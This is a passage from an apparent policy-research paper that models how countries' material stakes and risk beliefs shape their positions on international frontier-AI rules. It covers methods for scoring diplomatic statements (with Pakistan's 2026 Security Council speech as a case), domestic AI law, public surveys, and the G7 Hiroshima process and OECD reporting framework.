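The table applies the model to a rule that would make testing mandatory and let an international institution verify it. L and r are the same as before.

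| Role | C + K | A | Support begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of leading labs | 10 | 0 | p = 5% |
| Constrained challenger | 8 | 4 | p = 2% |
| Chokepoint supplier | 4 | 2 | p = 1% |
| Compute host | 3 | 2 | p = 0.5% |
| Mineral exporter | 1 | 1 | any p above zero |
| Renter | 1 | 2 | any p |

The order in which countries would refuse matters more than the percentages. If every government put the risk at 3%, only the country hosting the leading labs would refuse. At 1%, the challenger would refuse too, and the chokepoint supplier would be undecided.

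**Host of leading labs.** The United States is the clearest case. Testing would slow its companies and reduce their secrecy, and an international verifier would share information that Washington can now obtain alone. The United States should therefore accept voluntary principles but oppose mandatory testing by an outside body, and prefer to set rules nationally. On access, it should favour selling to chosen partners over any general right to the technology. But a limit that froze every country's AI at its current level would protect the American lead, so K would be negative and the United States might support the rule even though it looks very strict.

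China is the **constrained challenger**. Testing would burden its companies too, but a global institution could give Beijing an equal voice with the United States and a place to argue against export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. These stakes suggest that China will support rules made at the UN and demand wider access, but resist inspections of its own data centres unless it gets some relief from the export controls.

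The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are chokepoint suppliers with no leading frontier lab. Model testing would place little direct burden on them, so their material stakes predict that they will support it. Their position on verification is harder to predict because they could gain influence by hosting inspections but would lose some if an international body took over export licensing. The Dutch loss might be smaller than it seems, since the United States already has a say over ASML's exports. Overall, these stakes predict that all three will support verification that leaves their licensing powers intact, and that they will seek a role in deciding the details.

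**Compute host.** Singapore and, increasingly, the United Arab Emirates earn money from data centres that serve foreign customers. Common rules would stop developers from moving their training to a laxer country. A compute host should therefore accept fairly strict rules if its competitors have to follow them, and oppose duties that fall only on the country where the chips are located. The UAE also needs American approval for its chips, which may draw it towards Washington's position, but that is a rival explanation and does not belong in K.

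**Renter.** Strict testing would protect Kenya and most other countries at someone else's expense. Their material stakes therefore predict that they will support it, prefer a forum in which every state has a vote, and put most of their effort into securing access. A renter might still object if it expected testing to raise prices or keep the best models in rich countries.

**Mineral exporter.** Farrell and Newman exclude goods with many suppliers and no network infrastructure from their theory, because buyers can go elsewhere. An exporter of a common mineral therefore has little leverage to protect. Its material stakes predict that it will take a position close to the renter's and ask for investment in refining. It would be less enthusiastic than the renter if it feared that slower data centre construction would reduce its sales. China's gallium is a chokepoint, so this prediction does not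 cover it.

Some countries combine several roles. Britain would bear only part of the loss from slowing down Google DeepMind, because the company is American-owned. France and Canada have labs that trail the leaders, and they have less to lose than the United States, which hosts the leading labs. An analyst can add up the losses and gains from each role. The totals should put these three countries between the renters and the United States.

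### Ideas as a cause in their own right

Beliefs enter this model through p, which the formula takes as given. Political scientists who study ideas object that this leaves out much of what needs explaining. Even a purely self-interested government needs beliefs about cause and effect before it can tell which policy serves its interests. If the problem is new and technical, the government may not know what those interests are.

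Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, looked at who supplies that picture. He defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Leaders often turn to such experts after a shock shows them how little they understand. The experts explain how the problem works and which responses might help, and the leaders may then revise their view of the national interest. If some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis.

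Such experts could supply p, L and r for AI. They could also change what ministers count as a cost. For example, a minister who came to see untested models as a commercial liability would no longer treat testing only as a burden on industry.

Ideas seem to have had this effect in nuclear arms control. Adler (1992) traced how the ideas of American arms-control experts became the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union and the starting point for the agreement limiting anti-ballistic missiles. These experts were split into several factions with some common ground, so a community may not need full agreement to have influence. Similarly, AI experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, but they may still agree that developers should test models before release.

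Climate policy also offers some evidence about political leaders. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe an interview study by Yasuko Kawashima, who asked experts how five industrialised countries had arrived at their carbon dioxide policies. The experts considered political leaders one of the most decisive factors in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, where leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost. Neither variable in the original typology easily explains this.

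The case for ideas has limits. Haas acknowledged that the distribution of power still strongly affects whether governments do what experts recommend. One study in the collection he introduced, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could reach agreement only in areas away from the main political disputes. Frontier AI is not such an area. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research on epistemic communities had concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases, which makes it a weak basis for forecasting the positions of many countries at once.

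Experts may also have their own interests, particularly if they work for AI companies. According to Haas, an epistemic community differs from an interest group in that its members would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect.

To show that ideas have an independent effect, researchers need cases where beliefs differ but holdings are the same. Haas and his colleagues compared the same country at different times, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Either comparison would work for AI. If two countries with similar holdings took different positions after only one of them had received detailed expert advice, holdings alone could not explain the difference.

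### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

A sceptic can object that an analyst can always find an interest to fit the outcome, and this model doesn't prevent that. With the numbers above, an analyst could explain any American refusal by assuming that p was below 5%, and any signature by assuming that it was higher.

The remedy is to set each quantity before looking at countries' positions. Each country's role has to come from a dated profile of its holdings. Nobody can measure C, K and A precisely, so the analyst can rank countries on each, from most to lose to least. The value of p must come from what a government has said about the danger, never from how it voted. To forecast from holdings alone, the analyst gives every country the same p, so that only material stakes can produce differences.

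Each prediction also needs an observation that would count against it. The ones below assume the same rule as before, with mandatory testing and international verification.

| Role | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|
| Host of leading labs | It supports the rule while describing the risk as low |
| Constrained challenger | It accepts inspections of its data centres without any relief from chip controls, while describing the risk as low |
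| Chokepoint supplier | It opposes mandatory testing even though its licensing powers would stay intact |
| Compute host | It opposes the rule even though competing hosts would have to follow it |
| Renter | It rejects the rule even though it would pay little and gain a vote |
| Mineral exporter | It leads the opposition to the rule |

When one of these things happens, the analyst has to record an error. If the analyst then discovers a new cost, such as a pending trade deal, they can add it to K in the next version of the model, but the old prediction still counts as an error. The new version then has to predict other cases.

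One wrong prediction would not refute the approach. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta presented their model as a first estimate of countries' likely positions, and argued that anyone who adds factors should show that these substantially improve the explanation. That standard is reasonable for AI too. If renters split evenly on a rule that costs them almost nothing, the model has failed where it should be most reliable. An unexpected vote by a country that combines three roles is a much smaller problem.

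The predictions for the United States and China deserve less credit than the others even if they hold. Both countries' positions of September 2026 were public before anyone wrote this model down, and the role of constrained challenger exists largely because a simpler rule about big AI industries did not correctly predict China's position. Fair tests for these two countries would use proposals they have not yet answered and older positions that were not used to define the roles.

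## Scoring positions and measuring risk beliefs separately

Testing these predictions requires rules for scoring countries' positions from diplomatic documents. It also requires a measure of what each government believes about the danger, taken from different documents.

### From documents to positions

A government that votes for a resolution or signs a declaration might also have accepted a stricter one, so an analyst should record its position as a range. If a government signs a text with a strictness score of 1, its position lies between 1 and 4. If it later refuses a text that scores 3 and explains that mandatory testing goes too far, the range narrows to between 1 and 2. An unexplained refusal does not narrow the range, because the government may have objected to a paragraph on another subject or found the text too weak.

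A government chooses its own words in a speech, so the speech can often be given a single score. Amendments are more precise because they show which way a delegation wants to move the text and how far, as when it proposes replacing "shall test" with "are encouraged to test". Bailer and Weiler built their climate data from such proposals, but governments rarely publish their amendments to G7 or summit texts on AI.

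The strictness score has five steps. The table gives a sample wording for each, some of it from speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. The wording for step 4 is invented.

| Score | What the government supports | Sample wording | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejects the process | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | United States |
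| 1 | Talks or voluntary principles | Praise for the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | Japan |
| 2 | Common standards and incident reporting | Common standards for measuring capabilities, and fast systems for reporting incidents | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI |
| 3 | Mandatory testing | Developers must test the most capable models before release | Signatories of the September 2026 call |
| 4 | An international institution able to verify | "An agency shall inspect data centres and confirm compliance" | Invented |

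A government's score is the highest step it clearly supports. The signatories of the September call asked for mandatory testing but only asked UN members to *explore* an institution that could enable verification, so the call scores 3, with a note that it leans towards 4. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That is close to step 4, but he did not say who would do the verifying.

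Legal form does not count towards the score. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, but a convention can impose strong duties or almost none. His speech scores 1 unless his government explains what the convention would require. Proposals about weapons do not count either, because a government can want to ban autonomous weapons but want no rules for commercial AI models.

Each document gets its own score, so a government can have several. The United States scores 0 for its Security Council speech, but the Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents, which would score higher. Averaging the two would hide that the United States objects to some forums more than others.

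### Who sets the rules and who gets access

The other two parts of a stance have no natural order, so they need categories instead of a scale. Three categories are enough for who sets the rules: each state for itself, a group of chosen states, or all states together. India's foreign minister, who defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", belongs in the first. Japan's preference for the Hiroshima process belongs in the second. The prime minister of Barbados, who wanted every state to help set the rules, belongs in the third.

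Access also has three categories. A government can favour supplying chosen partners, as the United States does. It can support assistance, such as training and funds for poorer countries. Or it can ask for open access, meaning that nobody should withhold the technology on safety or security grounds. Some governments ask for both assistance and open access, and the analyst should record both.

The analyst should report the three parts separately and never add them up into one score.

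### Pakistan's statement, line by line

Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke at the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. By then, some AI companies, researchers and politicians were calling for slower, or "paced", development of frontier models. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Dar took these calls seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The fullest press account is Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The table scores his main points. A dash means the line contains no evidence on that part of the stance.

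| What Dar told the Council | Strictness | Who sets the rules | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans must keep control of AI at every stage, including how fast its capabilities grow | 1 | – | – |
| The world needs guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks | 1 | – | – |
| Pakistan takes calls for pacing seriously | – | – | – |
| Pacing must not become gatekeeping | – | – | Open |
| If a few set the pace and restrict the rest, safety turns into "technological exclusion" | – | All states | Open |
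| Decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals" | – | All states | – |
| Talks belong in forums open to every state, under the UN | 1 | All states | – |
| Pakistan is a founding member of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation | 1 | Unclear | – |
| Practical tools should reduce mistrust and manage risks from military and "foundational" AI | 1 or 2 | – | – |
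| Countries should bridge the AI divide and promote equitable access | – | – | Assistance, open |

Overall, Pakistan scores 1 for strictness, wants all states to set the rules and asks for wider access. Dar's line about practical tools is the hardest to score. The tools could include a shared system for reporting incidents, which would be step 2, but he called them confidence-building measures, a term that also covers hotlines and exchanges of information between armies. His mention of "regulations" is no stronger evidence, since he did not say what they should require or whether they should be international.

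The line about pacing gets no strictness score because the scale measures how demanding the rules are, and a slowdown can be voluntary or compulsory. Guterres had drawn this distinction a week earlier, when he told reporters that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Support for slowing down needs a separate entry of yes, no or conditional. Pakistan's entry is conditional, and the American entry is no because Kratsios told the same meeting that rapid progress was no reason to press pause, as Shang and Tan reported.

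Dar objected to a few countries controlling the slowdown. He also welcomed the recognition that no single country or company can manage the risks alone, and that competition is driving a race nobody can win safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). Somebody who read only his gatekeeping remark might wrongly score Pakistan as an opponent of safety rules.

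The choice of source can also affect a score. Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan's commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026), a three-paragraph report by the state broadcaster, covers the arms race and equitable access but not pacing. Scorers should use the foreign ministry's own text where there is one. The UN also offers automatic transcripts of its meetings, but it warns on the page for *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) that these are not official records.

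### Silence, signatures and joint texts

It is easy to infer too much about a government's position from a text adopted without a vote. A G7 text at least shows what every member will accept. In the UN General Assembly, a government that dislikes a resolution can ask for a vote, but it may keep quiet because it expects to lose. An analyst should therefore leave a government's position blank unless it co-sponsored the resolution or explained its view.

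A government that doesn't mention AI or sign a declaration does not necessarily oppose AI rules. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate. Scoring the other 66 speakers at 0 would count them all as hostile to AI rules, when many may simply have had a war or a debt crisis to talk about. Similarly, a government may fail to sign a declaration because nobody invited it, its cabinet had just fallen or its ministry needed more time. Absence is evidence of a government's position only when the government had a real chance to join and explained why it did not.

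A government gives up little by signing a non-binding text, so its signature is weak evidence of its position. Recording a range does not solve this, because the range assumes that the government would honour its signature. The analyst should note what the signature obliges the government to do, and then look for any sign that it has acted at home.

Joint statements don't show what negotiators struck out. Suppose one government wanted inspections, another wanted no rules, and they settled on voluntary principles. Both have now signed a text that scores 1. Earlier drafts, leaked amendments and interviews with delegates can reveal some of the difference between their positions. Without these sources, the analyst should treat the statement as one piece of evidence about the group, rather than a separate piece about each member.

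Governments also borrow positions from one another. *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, from the country's UN mission in Geneva, begins by aligning Pakistan with a statement Indonesia delivered for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. A scorer should mark these positions as borrowed and give more weight to what Pakistan added in its own words.

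### The circularity problem

Governments usually describe the danger and announce their position in the same speech. Dar told the Council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, and in the same sentence he concluded that a few governments should not decide how to manage them. The shared risk may be his reason for that demand, or his officials may have settled on the demand and then looked for an argument to support it.

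Suppose 20 governments choose their positions purely to protect their industries. Their speechwriters then add a paragraph about the danger to match, alarming if the government wants strict rules and calm if it does not. An analyst who measured belief from those paragraphs would predict all 20 positions correctly, so the method would favour the belief explanation even though belief had caused none of the positions.

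The scorer can make this worse, because someone who has just read a demand for mandatory testing will tend to see alarm in an ambiguous sentence about risk. Different people should therefore score positions and beliefs, using different documents for each.

A government's belief in a danger can be scored on its own scale, as low if the government calls the fears exaggerated, medium if it names a grave danger without saying that it is likely, and high if it says that grave harm is likely or has begun. A document that does not discuss the danger gets no score. Misuse, loss of control and military dangers need separate scores because a government may worry about only one of them.

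The simplest remedy is to use only documents from before a cut-off date, set earlier than the proposal became public. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN guided AI to ensure global stability* reports that, a year before Dar's speech, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Council that autonomous munitions had reportedly been used between nuclear-armed states for the first time, in the recent fighting with India. In their disarmament statement, Pakistan's diplomats asked whether humans would still hold the "off switch" as AI reached the battlefield. Both statements are good evidence of concern about AI in war, but much weaker evidence that Pakistan expects a commercial model to escape its developer's control.

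Documents written after a country has taken its position fail the test, even if their content fits. In November 2026 Pakistan's envoy insisted that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). By then Pakistan had already taken its position on pacing, and its diplomats had a reason to stay consistent with it.

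The best earlier documents are those that officials wrote for another purpose, such as national risk registers, intelligence assessments and technical guidance. China's official risk framework for AI is one example. Officials could not have written these documents to fit the particular position being scored, but economic interests may still have shaped the government's view of the danger years before the speech.

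### What governments have done at home

Domestic law is harder to fake than a speech, because officials, companies and courts have to live with it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The sample consisted of the European Union and 19 others:

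- Europe: Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan
- the Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru
- Africa and the Middle East: Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

None of them counted as the home of a frontier developer. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. Britain is in the sample even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

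Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a rule as absent only after a complete search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The search left out defence and national security. The researchers chose the sample for its variety, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

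They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas without any binding law. South Africa had no provisions in any area, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, 90 allowed or required self-assessment and only six were binding. Two of those six applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about Korea, because their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. They also found that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty for AI providers to report incidents.

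Bans rarely covered the worst dangers. Of 127 bans, 90 concerned how people use AI and 24 concerned what a system can do. Only one dealt with help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

These findings are a useful check on the positions countries take abroad. The UAE's foreign minister signed the call for mandatory testing, but his country has no binding law that requires developers to test their models. Britain's foreign secretary promised to pursue global standards, but Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Nigeria's proposed rules are stricter than its position abroad. Its vice president told the General Assembly that the country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", yet a bill that Nigeria's parliament has not passed would place mandatory duties on AI providers.

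A treaty signature can also be a poor guide to a country's position. Eight of the jurisdictions negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, but none of them took on a duty aimed specifically at general-purpose AI by doing so.

Weak law at home does not prove that a government thinks the danger is small. A country without frontier labs cannot easily regulate a model while a foreign company is training it, and may see international rules as its only way to do so. Non-binding guidance can also have more force than it appears to. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Laws also reflect material stakes as well as beliefs, so a government that considers the danger serious may still leave its own industry alone.

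The budgets of AI safety institutes have some of the same weaknesses, but they are easy to compare over time. An analyst should measure government spending on testing models for dangerous capabilities as a share of GDP, excluding funds for promoting AI. A rise before a negotiation suggests growing concern. The level is harder to interpret, because a country with a large AI industry may fund an institute to help its companies sell their products.

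Whether an institute can act on its findings also matters. Schwab and colleagues found 11 jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's had that power. This suggests that many governments want to know more about the risk before they decide what to do, so an institute without that power is better evidence of medium belief than of high belief.

### What the public thinks

Surveys have the advantage that speechwriters don't edit the answers. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 of them between January and April 2025, and used a separate survey for the United States. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was highest in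 the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. These answers concern who should set the rules, and they suggest that many voters would be uneasy about leaving this to either of the countries with the most frontier labs.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked directly about regulation in a larger survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

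The Pew results are a poor guide to what governments do. Americans are among the most worried in the survey, but their government rejects global governance of AI. South Koreans are the least worried, yet their parliament has passed one of the few binding laws that apply to AI developers. Pew's question covers the use of AI in daily life, so the answers probably reflect worries about jobs and false information as much as about biological weapons or loss of control. Both surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

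Public opinion is a better measure of the pressure on a government than of what the government itself believes. It is most useful for choosing between readings of ambiguous earlier documents, or for explaining why a government changed its stance when its official assessments stayed the same.

### Scoring in pairs

Two people should score every document independently, after agreeing on written rules and practising on a few texts excluded from the test. Those scoring positions should not see the countries' holdings or the predictions, and country names should be removed where possible. Removing names will not always hide the country, since a speech about the Hiroshima process is obviously Japanese, but it helps with less familiar speakers.

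The pair then compare results before discussing them. Simple agreement is misleading because two people would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two scorers classify 20 speeches by who should set the rules. The first assigns 8 to "each state", 4 to "chosen states" and 8 to "all states". The second assigns 6, 6 and 8. They agree on 16 speeches, a proportion of 0.80. Chance alone would give (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.34. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore (0.80 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a related measure, recommended a minimum of 0.8, or about 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

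To measure agreement on strictness, the two scorers should use weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts less than one between 0 and 4. If they disagree often, the rules are probably unclear. The scorers should then rewrite the rules and score a new set of documents, because they will remember discussing the old ones.

Schwab and colleagues assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher, and a second researcher checked only doubtful records. Outside experts could catch missing laws under this system, but nobody can calculate how often two researchers would have classified the same provision the same way.

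After recording how closely they agreed, the two scorers can discuss their differences and let a third person settle any that remain. They should keep their original scores so that the analyst can run the test with each scorer's original set and again with the final one. If holdings are the better predictor with one scorer's numbers and beliefs are the better predictor with the other's, the result depends on who read the speeches and should not count for either explanation.

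## Positions in the G7 Hiroshima process and the OECD

These scores are difficult to apply to the G7 and the OECD, because their members publish only what all of them can accept. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles were the first intergovernmental text on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed them. The Principles are not binding, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, based its own AI principles on them, so a government can support them and still hold almost any position on frontier AI.

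### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders discussed AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its binding AI Act. They promised to be "respectful of legally binding frameworks" and left room for other approaches, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A government could therefore join whether or not it planned to legislate. In October the leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for developers.

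The G7 has no permanent staff to follow up on such a code, so its leaders asked the OECD to design a way for companies to report what they were doing. The OECD drew up a voluntary questionnaire with officials, companies, academics and civil society, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested it, and the OECD launched it in February 2025.

The questions follow the code's 11 actions. A company explains, for example, how it assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them, and a report does not certify that the company complies with the code. Version 2.0 of the framework, which the OECD (2026) launched in May 2026, is simpler and lets model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI answer different questions. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, found that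 the framework's flexibility attracted varied participants but made their reports hard to compare.

The OECD lists each reporting organisation with its home country.

| Home country | Reports in 2025 | Version 2.0 reports by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
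| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Britain, Italy, China | 0 | 0 |

Most of the frontier labs that report, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are based in the United States, but most of the reporting organisations are not. The number of French organisations reporting rose from none to ten in the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. The ten include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, but not Mistral, which had pledged to report. Japan, the original sponsor, had the most reports in 2025. The most likely explanation for the French and Japanese numbers is that governments recruit companies for a process they are promoting. The simpler form may have helped small French companies, but it was equally available to British and Italian ones.

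These numbers are therefore poor evidence of holdings or beliefs about risk. They are also poor evidence of a government's position, since American labs kept reporting in 2026 while the White House was rejecting global governance of AI. Britain's count is zero partly because Google owns Google DeepMind, and a report from Google counts as American.

### The Evian meeting

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian, France, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order forced Anthropic to suspend access to the models for all its customers, as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. This gave European governments and Canada a recent example of how depending on American labs could leave them without access to advanced models.

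On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller AI companies from the other member countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted a group of democracies to define standards for frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum on evaluating and testing them, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned that American companies could become "unassailable" abroad if the United States owned the standards. The leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

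Very little of this reached the agreed text. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the risks and opportunities, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The paragraph sets no standards and does not require testing. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) says the leaders committed to common standards for assessing AI models. The growth statement contains no such commitment, so a scorer should find the original wording before counting the commitment.

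Japan's finance minister said in October that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Digital ministers met online on 20 October, but the result on frontier AI was a statement by the French chair. The statement mentions a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, but only as an option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

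### What each member pressed for

| Member | Main holdings | What it pressed for |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Wafers, equipment and over 95% of one essential material | The Hiroshima process as the common base |
| United States | Most frontier labs, chip design, most AI compute | Control over who uses its models; narrower wording on energy |
| France | Mistral, behind the leaders | Standards set by democracies; attention to AI's energy use |
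| Germany | Optics and lasers for ASML | Little that is distinct in public |
| Italy | Smaller labs such as Domyn | The reporting framework, during its 2024 presidency |
| Canada | Cohere, behind the leaders; planned data centres | Access to AI, then an international safety organisation |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | Little that is distinct in public |
| European Union | ASML and its suppliers | Access to American models and joint work on security |

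Japan's main stake here is the Hiroshima process. At the October meeting, its internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to share risk assessments and to spread the G7's values through a wider group of supporting countries. 春夏冬 points out that countries would have to compete again over who designs and leads a new institution, whereas Japan can bring a framework it already runs to any effort that builds on existing work. Japan was also not among the first signatories of the September call for UN members to explore a new institution. Wafers and chipmaking equipment explain none of this, so a profile of Japan's compute holdings misses its interest in protecting the process.

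The EU already makes developers evaluate their most advanced models, so its domestic law would score 3 for strictness, but in the G7 it has settled for voluntary terms. At Evian, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen emphasised access instead, saying it was in the "mutual interest" of Europeans and Americans to be able to use the best models safely (The National, 2026). A bloc that controls a chokepoint in the compute supply chain but has no leading lab would be expected to take this position.

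Canada changed its emphasis the most. It held the G7 presidency in 2025, when the leaders' summit mostly left out the governance of leading AI models, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. G7 ministers meeting in Montréal that December emphasised competitiveness and prosperity (G7, 2025). In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". By September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, was talking to G7 counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

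Canada's holdings cannot have changed much in nine months, so they alone do not explain the change. The summer's incidents may have raised the government's estimate of the danger. But the American order also gave Canada a stronger reason to want a voice over technology it buys from abroad. In the model, the order raises A, the gain in access or voice, without changing p, the believed chance of grave harm.

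Britain's position is harder to determine. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), but a bilateral agreement does not show what British officials argued for in the G7.

### Why the agreed texts hide most differences

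The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto judged that G7 members were sharing fewer principles because President Trump diverged from the others. This is hardly noticeable in the agreed texts, partly because the G7 works by consensus.

The voluntary terms matter as much. Suppose a government loses 0.1 by joining a voluntary reporting scheme, counting both compliance and lost leverage, and gains 0.2 in influence over future standards. It should join even if it believes the chance of grave harm is zero. Its holdings in the compute supply chain don't affect the choice, because the scheme doesn't threaten them. Explanations based on beliefs about risk and on holdings therefore both predict that every country will sign, which an analyst could predict without knowing anything about the countries.

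The members are also all rich countries with some AI industry of their own, and all except the United States are American allies. Even if they disagreed openly, their positions would not show how a poor country or a rival of the United States would behave.

### Deleted words and stray brackets

Small changes in wording show more about countries' positions than their signatures do. When the OECD published the first company reports in April 2025, its *A milestone in international AI transparency* referred to developing AI in a "safe, secure, and trustworthy manner". The G7 ministers who met in Paris on 29 May 2026 instead wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy". They named design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse, including help with chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

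*France says digital G7 priorities include security, AI uptake, children's safety* (Newman and Coin-Deleau, 2026) reports that France had already chosen AI security as a priority for its presidency in February. Pressure from Washington may therefore not be why the G7 declaration omits the word "safe". The British government's notice for the same declaration lists "AI safety" among its subjects. British officials may have preferred the old term, or whoever wrote the web page may have used it out of habit.

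Loss of control does appear in the French chair's October statement. The summer's incidents may have persuaded the ministers to take it more seriously. However, a chair can publish wording that some members would not sign, so the change does not prove that all seven governments had come to share the concern.

The clearest dispute was over France's proposal that the Paris declaration recognise AI's environmental impact, which the United States resisted. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the final text covers only energy consumption. France's digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, said that when the talks began Washington had not accepted that the issue needed discussion. The published declaration still has two stray closing brackets in its passage on energy. Diplomats put square brackets around wording they have not yet agreed on,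 so these are probably left over from the dispute.

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so any limit on energy use would affect it first. That could explain its position, but the administration's wider views on climate policy could explain it equally well. The strictness score covers only safety rules, so it excludes energy use.

Governments divided more sharply over access to models, and here what each country held in the supply chain better explains its position. The United States, home to the leading labs, decided who could use their models, while other countries asked for guaranteed access or for alternatives. Washington cited national security, so concern about misuse may have contributed. But a government worried only about misuse would have less reason to restrict access by nationality.

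### Countries that join without a lab

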